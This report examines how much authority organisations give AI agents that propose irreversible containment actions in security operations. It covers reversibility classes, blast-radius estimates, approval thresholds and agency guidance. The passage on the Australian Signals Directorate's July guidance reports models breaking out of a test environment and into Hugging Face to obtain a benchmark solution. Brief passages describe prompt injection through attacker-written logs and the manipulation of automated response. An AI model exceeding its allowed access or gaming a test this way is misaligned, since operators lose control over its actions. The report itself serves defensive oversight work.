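# How much authority to give AI agents that propose irreversible containment actions: previews, approval, rollback and escalation

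## What containment actions are and why an AI agent's authority over them needs limits

In computer security, containment is the part of incident response in which defenders stop a suspected attack from spreading. A containment action is a step that helps do this, such as cutting a laptop off from the network or disabling an account whose password an attacker may hold. In larger organisations, this work is usually done by a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors machines, networks and accounts and responds when something looks wrong. AI agents, which are language models connected to software that can act on other systems, now take part in this work. They can propose containment actions and, with the right permissions, carry them out within seconds, including some that nobody can undo. How much authority an organisation should give an agent depends on how good the evidence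 of an attack is, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone could repair that harm.

A SOC handles an incident in five overlapping stages: detection, investigation, containment, removal and recovery. Detection mostly starts with an alarm. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey for the security training institute SANS, the most common trigger for a response was an alert from the security software on workstations and servers, named by 86% of respondents. Automated alerts from the central log system were named by 78%, and evidence found while hunting for attackers by 63%. An analyst then investigates whether the alarm is real and which machines and accounts the attacker has reached. Containment keeps the attacker from reaching more of them. Removal, or eradication, gets rid of the malicious software and closes the gap that let it in. Recovery brings the systems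 back, often from backups.

### How defenders choose a containment action

NIST, the US standards institute, explained the purpose of containment in its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*: it gives a team time to work out a proper remedy. The choice of how to contain is much easier for a team that has settled its criteria beforehand, and the guide offered six:

- the potential damage to resources, and theft of them
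- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services, including those that outsiders use
- the time and resources that the step takes
- its effectiveness, since some steps contain an attack only partly
- its duration, from an emergency workaround that comes off after four hours to a permanent fix

The list still circulates, and AWS's *Containment*, a page in the cloud provider's own incident guide, refers readers to it. But in April 2025 the NIST guide that contained the list was replaced by *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which leaves it out. The revision explains that the details of incident response now change too often and vary too much for one static publication. It suggests instead that organisations build their own criteria from the type of incident, the duration of the measure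 and risk factors such as how critical the affected system is, what the incident does to operations and data, how far the attack has got, who the attacker seems to be, and recoverability.

Most of these newer factors describe the incident. The 2012 list contains more about the containment action itself, including the services it would interrupt and the evidence it might destroy. That emphasis is more useful for judging a machine's proposals, so the superseded list is worth keeping next to the current one. Neither edition's criteria for containment include whether defenders can reverse their own action. In the 2012 guide, "recoverability" meant the effort of recovering from the attack. Duration is the closest criterion, since a workaround meant to be removed after four hours has to be removable.

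Automated containment is older than AI agents. In NIST guidance, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider letting security software automatically quarantine malware or move an infected machine to an isolated network, as long as human responders can still choose and perform containment actions manually. They also want an organisation's incident policy to name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. An AI agent that can take any of these actions needs to be listed in the same policy.

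### What an agent adds, and the 02:10 case

Antivirus software quarantines a file because the file matches a rule or a pattern. An AI agent instead combines a language model with tools, outside data, memory and planning to pursue goals that people may have stated only loosely, as six national cyber agencies describe it in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The model produces only text, but some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. Software around the model passes each request to the relevant program, such as the one that manages the company's workstations, and returns the result as text that the model uses to write its next call. Most calls during an investigation only read information, such as a log or a list of recent logins, while containment calls change the systems they act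 on.

An attacker can exploit the same loop. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, describes a failure in which an agent mistakes untrusted content for an instruction, and notes that small compromises can grow over a long series of tool calls. A SOC agent is vulnerable to this because it routinely reads log entries, file names and emails that an attacker may have written.

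An invented case makes the choices concrete. A company has 2,000 workstations. At 02:10 its SOC agent finds signs of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. A program on one workstation is rewriting files on a shared file server, one after another, and it is using the account that runs the nightly backups. The agent proposes four actions:

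- isolate the workstation, which cuts its network connections except the one to the security team's console
- disable the backup account, so that nothing can log in with it
- isolate the file server
- wipe the workstation, erasing its disk

Ransomware would explain what the agent found. So would an administrator's badly written maintenance job.

Wiping is a removal step, because erasing the disk does little more to stop the spread once the workstation is off the network. It also destroys the evidence that NIST's 2012 guidance recommended copying before anyone altered the machine. The agent still proposes wiping, so the company needs to decide how to handle that proposal.

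That answer has two parts, authority and autonomy, which are easily confused. Authority is which actions the agent may take, and on which targets. Autonomy is how far it may use that authority without a person's approval. The company could let the agent isolate workstations without approval, let it isolate file servers only with approval, and give it no means of wiping anything. An inattentive approval of a wipe would then have no effect, because the agent has no authority to carry it out.

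A rule that the agent must ask first reduces its autonomy but leaves its authority unchanged. In the six agencies' example of excess authority, an organisation gives an agent that installs updates broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Tighter permissions would have protected the logs regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

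The agent proposes an action, and a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the AI model, checks it against fixed rules and allows, blocks or escalates it. A person approves or refuses escalated actions, and a tool, such as the workstation-management program, executes those that are allowed or approved. The agencies recommend a comparable separation of duties, with "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" as example roles, and recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges. If the company gives the agent the administrator password for the workstation-management program, the agent can execute its own proposals, and the wipe may happen before the policy engine checks it or the approver knows about it.

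### Wrongful containment and late containment

A SOC can make two kinds of containment mistake. A wrongful containment acts against something harmless. If the 02:10 program is a maintenance job, isolating the file server stops everyone who works from it, and disabling the account stops the backups. A late containment lets a real attack spread while the defenders wait. If the program is ransomware, it encrypts more of the file server and may spread to other workstations.

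One threshold governs both errors, so changing it to reduce one increases the other. If the company requires more proof before it acts, it will disrupt fewer uncompromised machines but give real attackers more time. Adding a human approver has a similar effect, because a person may catch the agent's mistake but needs time to wake up and read the request. Better detection would reduce both errors, but at 02:10 the company must work with the detection it already has. It can still set a different threshold for each action, based on the harm each error would do.

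There is a strong case for containing attacks quickly. NIST warned in 2012 that an attacker left in place could gain further access or compromise other systems, and Nelson and colleagues repeat the warning for teams that delay containment to watch an intruder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a 2026 guide for security leaders, describes how AI shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, which leaves defenders less time to respond.

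Fast containment can do damage even when the attack is real. In NIST's example, a malicious program regularly contacts another machine. When a responder disconnects the infected computer, the contact fails and the program encrypts or overwrites the whole disk. An attacker may also want defenders to overreact, and could exploit an agent that isolates file servers on thin evidence. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a May 2026 research paper listed by SANS, is about how outsiders can manipulate AI-driven response into disrupting the business it protects.

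### How many organisations let agents act unsupervised

Two SANS surveys from 2026 address this question only indirectly. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) surveyed 536 security and IT professionals whose organisations were using AI or planning to. Among those already using AI for security, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it runs with very little oversight.

That 7% is only a rough estimate of how common unsupervised containment is. It covers every security use of AI, including harmless ones such as summarising logs. It could also exclude some unsupervised containment, since a team whose AI isolates laptops by itself might have chosen "mature production" from the same list of answers. Because the survey left out organisations with no interest in AI, the share among all organisations is probably lower.

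Many more organisations already use AI for work close to containment. Bromiley found that 39% of respondents use it for automated incident response. Slightly fewer, 37%, are confident in AI decisions on incident response without human involvement, and only 30% are confident in AI alone to confirm that a threat is real, a judgement on which every containment action depends. They have reason for doubt, since 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two-thirds said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past twelve months, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times.

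Only a quarter of teams track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, and only 17% formally track its false-positive rate. A company that tracks neither has little basis for deciding how much autonomy to give its agent. Many have yet to decide. In the other SANS survey, with 444 respondents, Crowley found that 79% use AI tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. Outside a defined workflow, an agent's login permissions tend to be the only limit on its authority.

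### What the national cyber agencies ask for

CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies' starting position is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access.

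The agencies say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need a human's consent. High-impact actions should need approval in advance, and the agencies name system resets and the deletion of critical records as cases where an error could be serious enough to justify a human check. They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which fills the gap in NIST's criteria. A central checkpoint should verify the agent's identity and permission at each request, because a permission checked only at start-up may no longer be valid. Organisations should expand the agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures. The agencies support these recommendations with scenarios but give no measurements, so the advice rests on experienced judgement.

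The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July, after a test at OpenAI. The company had given several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, to obtain the solution. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its normal safeguards, so the episode is poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would do this. It does show that a capable model with a goal may bypass restrictions that its operators thought were secure.

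The Australian agency still thinks agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders if organisations use them appropriately, and it advises starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. People should approve high-impact or sensitive actions. Organisations should be able to halt an agent while it is working, review what it did and reverse its actions where necessary.

Read literally, the six agencies' restriction of agents to low-risk tasks would rule out much containment work, because isolating a busy file server is not low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is less restrictive. It foresees AI running several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI should propose containment for a human responder to review. Autonomous actions should be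 narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. The guide also asks for human approval of any "state-changing" action, which includes every containment action. Autonomous containment can meet that requirement only if people can approve a whole narrow class of actions in advance, which is probably what the agency means.

On that reading, the company could let its agent isolate the one workstation at 02:10 without waking anybody, if the company had approved such isolations in advance and could reconnect the machine afterwards. The agent could not wipe the disk on its own. The other two proposals are harder to classify, because whether they count as reversible depends on what the company has to be able to restore. An administrator can re-enable the backup account in a moment, but that does not bring back a backup that failed to run while the account was disabled. Reconnecting the file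 server is just as quick, but it does not recover work that people lost while the server was disconnected.

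## Sorting containment actions by whether they can be undone and how far they reach

Microsoft tells customers that their security team can undo every automatic containment action that its Defender security software takes. That is true of the settings Defender changes, but not of everything that follows from them, such as a missed backup. An undo button is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe to automate. A company gets a better answer by breaking each action into the separate changes it makes:

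1. List every change, including side effects such as sessions that end, jobs that fail, memory that disappears and outsiders who learn something.
2. For each change, name who could put it back with the permissions they already hold, and how long that would take at the hour when the action is likely to run.
3. Class the whole action by the change that is hardest to put back.
4. Estimate the blast radius, which is how many people, machines and services the action would harm if it turned out to be wrong.

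Three classes are enough for most decisions. An action is reversible if someone who already has the authority can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can restore that state exactly but someone can make up for the harm within a limit the company has accepted. It is irreversible if nobody can do either within acceptable limits.

Disabling the backup account has at least two effects. The account stops accepting logins, which an administrator can reverse in a minute. The nightly backup also fails at 02:10, and someone can only run a fresh one later, say at 07:00. If the company accepts that five-hour gap, the action is compensable. If the file server loses data during the gap, there may be no other copy of yesterday's work, which would make the action irreversible. The gap can also last much longer than five hours, because a failed backup job can go unnoticed for days.

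Companies often don't consider who can undo a change. Defender can automatically "contain" a user, which blocks that person's identity from reaching other machines. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, undoing this requires the Global Administrator role, which is highly privileged and which Microsoft advises customers to keep for emergencies. An analyst on the night shift probably doesn't hold that role, so containing a user is harder to undo quickly at night than isolating a machine, which takes the same steps to reverse as to apply.

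### Two ways to classify the same action

A test published in 2026 for security leaders who set agents' permissions classifies each change to a system as a write or a delete. A change is a write if the agent can reverse it in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a saved copy. If any of an action's changes fails that test, the whole action is a delete.

Isolating a machine is a write, because the agent can reconnect it from the same console. Disabling an account is also a write. Killing a process is a delete, because whatever the process held in memory is lost even if the service restarts. Quarantining a file is a delete too, because the file can be restored only from a copy in the quarantine store, which security software keeps for a limited time.

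Under this test, a delete is still classed as a delete when a backup exists, and the company records the backup or other safeguard next to the action. Backups and quarantine stores can fail because of a wrong setting or an expired retention period, and the company may find out only when it needs the copy. If safeguards could change the class, a team could also make any dangerous permission look mild by adding a recovery method, and the written policy would no longer show what the agent can destroy.

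Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed a finer scale of five Reversibility Classes, numbered R0 to R4, with a suggested policy for each:

- **No effect:** the call changes nothing outside the agent, which may act alone.
- **Restorable:** the agent can put back the exact earlier state. It may act and then notify someone.
- **Compensable:** a known further step reaches an equivalent state that the owner accepts, at a limited cost. The agent asks first, or draws on a budget that someone approved in advance.
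- **Hard to recover:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. The class also includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state. The agent asks every time.
- **Irreversible:** the action discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or make good. The agent never does this on its own, though a person may authorise it.

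An action counts as restorable only if the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is acting can already restore it without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A complete log of old settings doesn't make an action restorable if the agent lacks permission to apply them. A tool call's worst effect determines its class, and a tool that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as irreversible.

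The two schemes disagree about the most common containment actions. Isolating the 02:10 workstation is a write under the simpler test. On the five-class scale it is hard to recover, because it changes availability, so the agent would have to ask every time. Applied strictly, that rule would end unattended isolation and lose much of the speed that makes automated containment useful. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this class combines recovery that needs a person with a blanket treatment of access and availability. The write label seems more accurate for one idle workstation, but "hard to recover" is more accurate for the file server, because hundreds of people may lose work before anyone reconnects it. Each scheme puts both isolations in the same class, so the company also needs to consider the blast radius.

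They also disagree about saved copies. Waghmare and Sufi let a company lower an action's class to restorable if it declares what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The company must also confirm the copy before the action runs, and if the copy fails, the original class applies again. A company can settle this conflict by recording wiping as a delete in its permission policy and making a confirmed copy one condition for approving a particular wipe. The class in the policy should ignore backups because an agent may hold a permission for months, during which the backups may lapse, but a decision about one wipe can take account of a copy that somebody has just checked.

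The published schemes also disagree about disclosure. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes and treats a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible. Their rule is safer during an attack. If an agent emails a supplier about a suspected intrusion and the attacker is reading the supplier's mail, a correction can't undo the disclosure.

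### What published labels are worth

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that would let a company look these classes up instead of working them out. It covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They labelled 333 of the tools as having no effect, 115 as irreversible, and the remaining 88 as belonging to the three classes in between.

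Tools that follow the protocol can carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to convert these hints into their own classes and could compare the results with the registry for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 of them, about a quarter. The hints gave the stricter class in 85 cases and the laxer one in 33. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether an agent would need approval, and for 20 of those, the registry required approval but the hints did not. Some of the differences arise because the conversion rule cannot produce the class "compensable".

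The registry's own labels did little better on review. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI assistant and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. Most of the matches were at the two ends of the scale. The ratings agreed for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had labelled as having no effect or as irreversible, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes, including just one of the 31 labelled "restorable".

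Neither set of labels is a reliable standard for judging the other, so the mismatches do not show that half the registry is wrong, and a high match rate would not have shown that the labels were accurate. AI had helped to draft the registry, and Sufi approved the AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. The review does show that the classes are judgements that depend on unstated assumptions. Many differences depended on whether an outsider might have observed the change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether a possible failure should count. A containment policy has to settle the same points, and most containment actions belong in the middle of the scale, where the labels were least stable.

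So a vendor's label is a starting point. The company should record its reasons for each classification and have a second person classify the contested actions without seeing the first answer. Waghmare and Sufi planned to measure agreement among three raters, which would have provided much stronger evidence, but they have not done so.

### How the setting changes the class

Even a well-argued label can be wrong for a particular machine. Isolation is the clearest example because Microsoft's documentation lists many exceptions. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, which hosts several virtual machines on one physical computer, cuts off every virtual machine on it. An agent that isolates what its inventory lists as one server might disconnect a dozen services.

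Isolating a machine can also make it harder to reverse the isolation. A machine whose traffic all goes through a virtual private network can't reach Defender's cloud service once it is isolated, and machines behind some web proxies may not recover from isolation. If an isolated Windows machine stops responding, an administrator can download a script to release it, but the script works only on that machine and expires after three days. If the machine is a laptop in an employee's home, releasing it may have to wait until the employee is awake to help.

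Isolation can also take effect late. If the target is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, so a request the agent makes on Friday night could take effect on Monday morning, after the team has closed the incident as a false alarm.

Undoing a containment action doesn't always reverse the harm. Containing a user can end that person's remote sessions and every process running in them, so unsaved work is lost even if an administrator lifts the block immediately. Other harm depends on how long the action lasts. Isolating the file server for ten minutes at 02:10 may harm nobody, but if it stays isolated until 09:30, everyone who uses it loses part of the morning. It is useful to check whether the company can undo the action faster than the harm builds up.

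Lost evidence is easy to miss because nobody complains about it at the time. A ransomware process may hold its encryption key in memory, and killing the process destroys that copy of the key. Defender can first collect an "investigation package" from the machine, but the listed contents are records such as running processes, network connections and security logs, not a memory image. A responder who collects the package and then kills the process will have a record that the process existed but will lose the contents of its memory.

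A product may also bundle several changes under a mild name. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* describes a "stop and quarantine" action that stops running processes, moves the file into quarantine and deletes persistent data such as registry keys (Windows configuration entries). One request can cover up to 1,000 machines. To restore the file, an administrator runs a command on each machine, and the command covers files quarantined in the last 30 days. Some files that Defender quarantined as network threats may not be recoverable. The repair takes a few minutes on one laptop but could take a team days on 1,000 machines, which may exceed whatever limit the company has set for calling an action compensable.

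An ordinary investigative step can disclose confidential information. For example, Defender can run a suspicious program in Microsoft's cloud to analyze it. This is harmless for common malware, but if the file turns out to be the company's own unreleased software, an outside party now has a copy, and deleting the analysis report does not undo that.

### Estimating the blast radius

In this report, "blast radius" means the harm that a wrong containment action would do. Microsoft's incident graphs use the term for the systems an attacker could reach from a compromised one. Estimating either one depends on knowing the company's critical assets, which are the systems most others rely on, such as the servers that check logins. Microsoft warns that its graphs are incomplete if the customer hasn't fully defined its critical assets.

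Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, give a formula for the harm done by an action. Their system, GuardedAct, checks repairs that a language model proposes for failing online services. It starts from a map of which services depend on which, takes every service within three steps of the target, and computes

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

Here w(s) is how heavily people or programs use service s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated chance that action a degrades it. GuardedAct estimates p by trying the action on a simulated copy of the system and measuring how much of the time each service is much slower or more error-prone. Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps because effects further out made up less than 2% of the degradation they observed in a pilot study.

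Suppose that in the 02:10 case, using invented numbers, the file server has a weight of 1 and a payroll system that reads from it has a weight of 0.3. Isolating the server is certain to stop file access and has a 50% chance of stopping payroll, so the blast radius is 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15. Isolating a workstation that has a weight of 0.01 and that nothing else depends on has a blast radius of 0.01.

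The sum is easy to calculate, but its weights can mislead. GuardedAct bases them on each service's request rate, replays the latest five minutes of activity and looks 60 seconds ahead. At 02:10 the file server is almost idle, so this method would estimate little disruption from isolating it. The company should instead use the load it expects for as long as the isolation might last, which could include the start of the working day. A missing dependency is worse, because it adds nothing to the sum. Cai and colleagues warn that their estimate assumes a complete dependency map, which few companies have.

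Combining the blast radius with reversibility in a single score creates a different problem. GuardedAct does this with a "rollback confidence":

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident, and r(a) is a rating from 0 to 1 of how easily someone can undo that type of action. Actions that score at least 0.6 run without approval. In 500 trials with injected faults, repairs damaged 5.2% of healthy services under GuardedAct, compared with 25.6% when the model acted directly. GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a person.

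GuardedAct's combined score is unsafe for containment because a small blast radius can outweigh the fact that an action can't be undone. Disk wiping shows this, although it isn't one of the five repair actions GuardedAct chooses among, such as restarting a service. A wipe would have an r of 0, because nobody can undo it. If its blast radius were 1/400 that of isolating the file server, its rollback confidence would be 1 − 1/400, or 0.9975, and it would run without approval.

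*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores each action separately on blast radius, reversibility and the model's uncertainty about the outcome, and rejects any action that fails on even one. In its example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of fixing the fault, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, against 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache. In tests, the full system made harmful or failed repairs at a rate of 11.2%, compared with 15.2% for a version that used a single risk score. Some of that gap may come from caution, since the full system passed 36.5% of decisions to people and the single-score version only 15.2%. Both papers tested online services with artificial faults, so the numbers don't transfer to security containment. The case for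 separate limits doesn't depend on those numbers, because an action can affect a single laptop and still be permanent, as wiping it is.

The reach of an agent's permission matters too, because it can far exceed the reach of the action being proposed. Wiping the 02:10 workstation affects one machine, but a general permission to wipe workstations would let the agent wipe all 2,000. In March 2026, attackers erased devices at the medical equipment maker Stryker using Intune, Microsoft's service for managing a company's computers and phones. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* reported that they took over an administrator's account and sent the ordinary wipe command to almost 80,000 devices within hours. Krebs on Security's *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (2026) cited Irish news reports that the company had sent home more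 than 5,000 workers in Ireland, and that staff with Outlook on their personal phones had lost the contents of those phones. A defender's agent with the same permission could do the same damage by mistake.

### Replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one

Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an irreversible step, a better model or planning method cannot reduce the resulting loss. Only using different tools or reordering the work so that such steps come later can help. Their proof follows almost directly from how they define the classes, so it adds little new, but the advice is sound and easy to apply.

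The simplest change is to disable things before deleting them. A disabled account keeps its permissions and history. If an administrator deletes a Windows account and creates another with the same name, the new account doesn't inherit the old permissions, because Windows attaches those to a hidden identifier rather than to the name. The agent can also switch off a firewall rule and leave a person to delete it weeks later if nothing has broken. It can often pause a suspicious process, which keeps the process's memory available for copying, and leave the decision to kill it until afterwards.

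Narrower actions also help. When an attacker compromises a critical asset such as a domain controller (a server that checks logins), Defender can block only certain ports and directions of traffic so that the server keeps working for everyone else. Microsoft says Defender's automatic isolation covers only workstations and ends after a set time. A wrongful isolation therefore ends even if nobody notices it.

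The order of the steps largely determines how much harm the 02:10 wipe does. The agent isolates the workstation first and leaves it running, because shutting it down would erase the memory. A responder then copies the memory and the disk, stores both copies somewhere the attacker can't reach, and checks that they open. No one wipes the machine until those checks are done. The isolated workstation is no longer spreading anything, so waiting until morning does little harm. Checked copies make the wipe compensable, because the evidence and the user's files survive and the remaining harm is some time without a computer. Fitting a new disk and locking the old one away would achieve much the same.

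These substitutes have drawbacks. An attacker with administrator rights can re-enable a disabled account or resume a paused process, and a time limit can release a machine that is still infected. Restoring a saved copy can erase legitimate work done after the save, as Waghmare and Sufi found in their recovery experiments. If the gentler action would leave the attack running, the company may have to choose the harsher one and accept the loss.

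The table applies the procedure to eleven actions at the invented company. The classes assume an ordinary office network, and the last column gives a condition that would change the class or the speed of recovery.

| Action | Hardest change to put back | Usual class | Blast radius | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation (02:10) | Interrupted network sessions | Reversible while nobody is using it | One person | Compensable if a VPN or proxy blocks the release |
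| Disable the backup account (02:10) | The backup that fails to run | Compensable | Everyone whose files it protects | Irreversible if data disappears before the next good backup |
| Isolate the file server (02:10) | Lost working time and interrupted saves | Compensable | Everyone who works from it | Almost reversible if someone reconnects it before the working day |
| Wipe the workstation (02:10) | Evidence and files that exist only there | Irreversible | One person and the investigation | Compensable with checked copies of memory and disk |
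| Kill a process | The contents of its memory | Irreversible | Users of that program | Compensable if someone copies the memory first |
| Stop a program and quarantine its file | Lost memory and deleted registry keys | Compensable if the memory holds nothing needed | One machine to 1,000 | Irreversible if the quarantined copy expires |
| Contain a user | Ended sessions and unsaved work | Compensable | One person, or every job using that identity | Slower to undo if no Global Administrator is on call |
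| Restrict a machine to programs signed by Microsoft | Work that needs other programs | Reversible | One person | Compensable on a server that runs other software |
| Isolate a virtual machine host | Outages on every virtual machine | Compensable | Users of all those machines | Irreversible if the outage does harm that nobody can make good |
| Isolate a domain controller | Failed logins and the work they delay | Compensable | Potentially the whole company | Smaller reach if the block covers only certain ports |
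| Delete an account | Its identity and permissions | Irreversible | One person, or every job using it | Reversible if the agent disables it instead and no job fails |

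## Working out how much evidence each action needs

At 02:10 nobody at the company knows whether the program on the workstation is ransomware or a clumsy maintenance job. Sorting the agent's proposals by reversibility and blast radius shows how bad a mistake would be, but the company also needs to decide how sure it should be before acting. That depends on how the harm from a needless isolation compares with the damage an attack would do. From this comparison, the company can calculate the minimum probability of an attack that would justify each action.

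### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the cost of wrongful containment, and D the damage if the attack is real and nobody acts. Assume for now that containment stops a real attack completely and that leaving a harmless program alone costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because it does harm only when there is no attack. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pD. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C < pD, which rearranges to

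p > C / (C + D)

Suppose that isolating the 02:10 workstation by mistake costs 400, in any currency, and that leaving a real attack running on it costs 40,000. The threshold is 400/40,400, or about 1%. An agent that acted exactly at that threshold would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and the company would still break even, because one real attack costs as much as a hundred needless isolations. If isolating the file server by mistake costs 40,000 and leaving a real attack running on it costs 200,000, the threshold is 40,000/240,000, or about 17%.

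D should include only the damage that the action would prevent. When an agent proposes several steps at once, the early ones reduce the damage left for the later ones to prevent. A company that judges each proposal as if it were the only one counts the same damage several times, which makes the harshest actions look better than they are. The figure of 200,000 applies when the company has already isolated the workstation, but an attacker who holds the backup account could still reach the file server from another machine. If disabling the account cut the remaining damage to 20,000, the threshold for isolating the server would rise to 67%.

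Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived this rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that guessed from an email whether the reader wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't) and solved for the threshold probability, at which acting and not acting are equally good. The threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted pop-up is worse for someone deep in other work, so the threshold for interrupting them should be higher. The file server likewise needs a higher threshold at 10:00 than at 02:10, because a wrongful isolation does more harm during the working day.

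LookOut's users could also enter thresholds directly, and Horvitz pointed out that any threshold implies a view of the costs, even if nobody has written one down. Working out the implied costs is a useful way to check existing policies. For example, a rule that the agent may isolate a workstation only at 90% probability implies that C is nine times D, or that one person's lost morning is nine times as bad as ransomware, which few companies would accept.

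*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) scored attacks for damage and for the cost of responding. Its automated system responded only if the damage score was at least as high as the response score. An outsider gaining full control of a machine scored 100 for damage and 60 for response, so it was worth acting on. Scanning a network for weaknesses scored 2 for damage and at least 5 for response, so the system only logged it. On test data from a simulated military network, this rule achieved 88% to 96% of the largest possible saving, compared with 71% to 79% when the same detectors triggered a response to every attack they reported.

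Their rule compares damage with response cost but leaves out p, so it treats every detection as correct. That did little harm in their test, where the detectors misclassified fewer than 0.2% of connections, but the 02:10 alarm is much less reliable.

### When asking a person is cheaper

The company can also wake someone. This has four costs or risks:

- h, the cost of the person's attention
- w, the damage a real attack does while the agent waits for an answer
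- r, the chance that the person wrongly refuses when the attack is real
- a, the chance that the person wrongly approves when it isn't

The expected cost of asking is

h + p[(1 − r)w + rD] + (1 − p)aC

The company incurs h every time it asks the approver. If the attack is real, the approver usually agrees and the company suffers only the damage done while it waits, but a wrong refusal lets the full damage happen. If the program is harmless, a wrong approval causes the wrongful containment that asking was supposed to prevent.

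For the file server, let h be 50, w 10,000, r 0.1 and a 0.2. The formula simplifies to 8,050 + 21,000p, which gives these expected costs:

| Probability of attack | Do nothing | Ask | Isolate at once | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 8,260 | 39,600 | Do nothing |
| 9% | 18,000 | 9,940 | 36,400 | Ask |
| 30% | 60,000 | 14,350 | 28,000 | Ask |
| 70% | 140,000 | 22,750 | 12,000 | Isolate at once |

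Asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 4.5% and 52%. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 17%. LookOut also used two thresholds, doing nothing at low probabilities, asking the user at middling ones and acting at high ones. For the workstation, with the same approver and a w of 4,000, asking has the lowest expected loss only between 0.4% and 3.4%. Above that, the agent should isolate the machine without waking anyone.

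The cost of the person's time hardly matters here, because it accounts for only 50 of the fixed 8,050, and wrong approvals account for the other 8,000. If better information cut wrong approvals from 20% to 5%, asking about the file server would be worthwhile from 1.2% instead of 4.5%. An approver who agrees to everything is worse than no approver, because the company bears the costs of the question and the delay without preventing any wrongful isolations.

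In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) consider a similar case, in which a robot that has failed at a task can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If a wrong repair carries ten times the penalty of a retry and a question carries three times, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. With a lower penalty for questions, that threshold rises to 82%. If the penalty for a question is ten times that of a retry, the robot should never ask.

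They then told six open AI models the penalty for asking a question, and none adjusted properly to it. Three always asked, however high the penalty, and another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. These were small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) offers some evidence for doing the calculation outside the model. Its method estimates the probabilities that an instruction to a robot is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then uses ordinary arithmetic on a table of costs to choose whether to execute, ask or refuse. On household instructions, the method's average cost per decision was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives, one of which put the cost table in the prompt and let the model choose. In two unfamiliar settings, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons.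 The method had also learned from 432 labelled examples that the prompted models never saw, so its advantage can't be attributed to the arithmetic alone. Still, a company that has worked out thresholds of 4.5% and 52% has little reason to describe the costs to a model and rely on it to reach the same thresholds.

### From an alarm to a probability

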